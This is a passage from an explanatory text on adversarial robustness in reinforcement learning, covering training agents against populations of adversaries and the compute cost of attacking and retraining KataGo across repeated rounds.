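For example, suppose the robot applies a fixed sideways force x, the wind applies w, and the penalty is (x + w)². Training against w = 1 alone leads to x = −1, which has a penalty of 0 in that wind but 4 when the wind reverses. Training equally against w = 1 and w = −1 gives an average penalty of x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0. The penalty is then 1 in either wind, so the robot gives up perfect performance against one adversary to reduce its worst penalty from 4 to 1.

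Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent against a population of adversaries, so that if the agent adapted too closely to one, another could exploit the resulting weakness. They initialised the adversaries differently, chose one at random for each episode and updated each adversary only from the episodes it took part in. They tested the method on the simulated Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant robots.

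Agents trained against a single adversary did badly against adversaries from other training runs, while agents trained against a population of adversaries were robust to them. This test is milder than the one in Go because the unfamiliar adversaries had learned to exploit other agents, not the one they now faced. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a single adversary, but weaker evidence that training against a population protects an agent from an adversary trained to exploit it. A drawback of larger populations is that each adversary gets fewer training episodes.

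Sampling adversaries uniformly may give too little weight to the most dangerous ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, instead train the agent on its average performance against the k adversaries in a group that it does worst against. Setting k to 1 gives worst-case training, and setting it to the size of the group gives the ordinary population method. They report more robust agents than with either a single adversary or uniform sampling.

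They also prove that if a group of adversaries is varied enough, its most harmful member is nearly as harmful as the worst possible adversary. But the theorem gives only a minimum size for such a group, and the many variants of the cyclic attack suggest that the number needed could be far larger. They acknowledge that constructing a group with guaranteed variety is intractable.

### Patching failures or raising the cost of attack

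A sceptic could conclude that retraining only fixes specific failures. Tseng and colleagues set a demanding standard for robustness, calling an agent *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a well-chosen moment, couldn't consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of their defended networks met this standard, since an amateur could have stopped the attacks. Retraining had taught KataGo to handle many ring-shaped groups of stones, but not the general rule for handling them.

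Retraining may not fix even the failure it targets. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), StarCraft II agents retrained against three fixed adversaries still won only 44% of games under attack, compared with 82% without an attack.

Defenders of retraining reply that a repair can be worthwhile if it makes the next failure harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the Go experiments, reports that new attacks needed more computing than attacks on the undefended KataGo. To check this claim, the table separates the computing used for new training from that used to train any earlier opponent the attacker started from. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100 graphics processor.

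| Network attacked | Attacker's starting point | New training, GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | May 2023 attacker | 1,098 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | May 2023 attacker | 293 | 75% |
| After nine rounds | Eighth-round attacker | 1,005 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Original attacker | 211 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Early version of original attacker | 1,237 | 4% |

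The total compute needed for an attack did rise. Including all the earlier training it built on, the attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, about 1.7 times as much as the original attacker. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337, or 3.3 times as much. But someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, about an eighth of what the original attacker took. The reply therefore holds better for attackers who start from nothing than for those who can build on earlier attacks.

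The amount of search also affected how well the nine-round network resisted new attackers. When it used 256 visits, one new attacker won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original attacker needed to exploit the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, both new attackers had almost stopped improving. This plateau may have been temporary, because the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

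Once an attack is known, repairing the weakness takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training its opponents took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Wu's repair, which started some training games from known weaknesses, probably took even less. KataGo used about 18,400 GPU-days of training between December 2022 and May 2024, so if 0.3% of that went to these games, they used about 55 GPU-days.

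The defender has the advantage in these figures only if someone else finds the attacks. A developer who waits for others to report them can fix each weakness with little effort, but the agent remains vulnerable until the report arrives. Finding attacks before release adds the effort of the search. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend work on more efficient ways to generate many different attacks. They also suggest defences that update the agent while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. All their attackers trained against a frozen network, so their results don't show how well such a defence would work.
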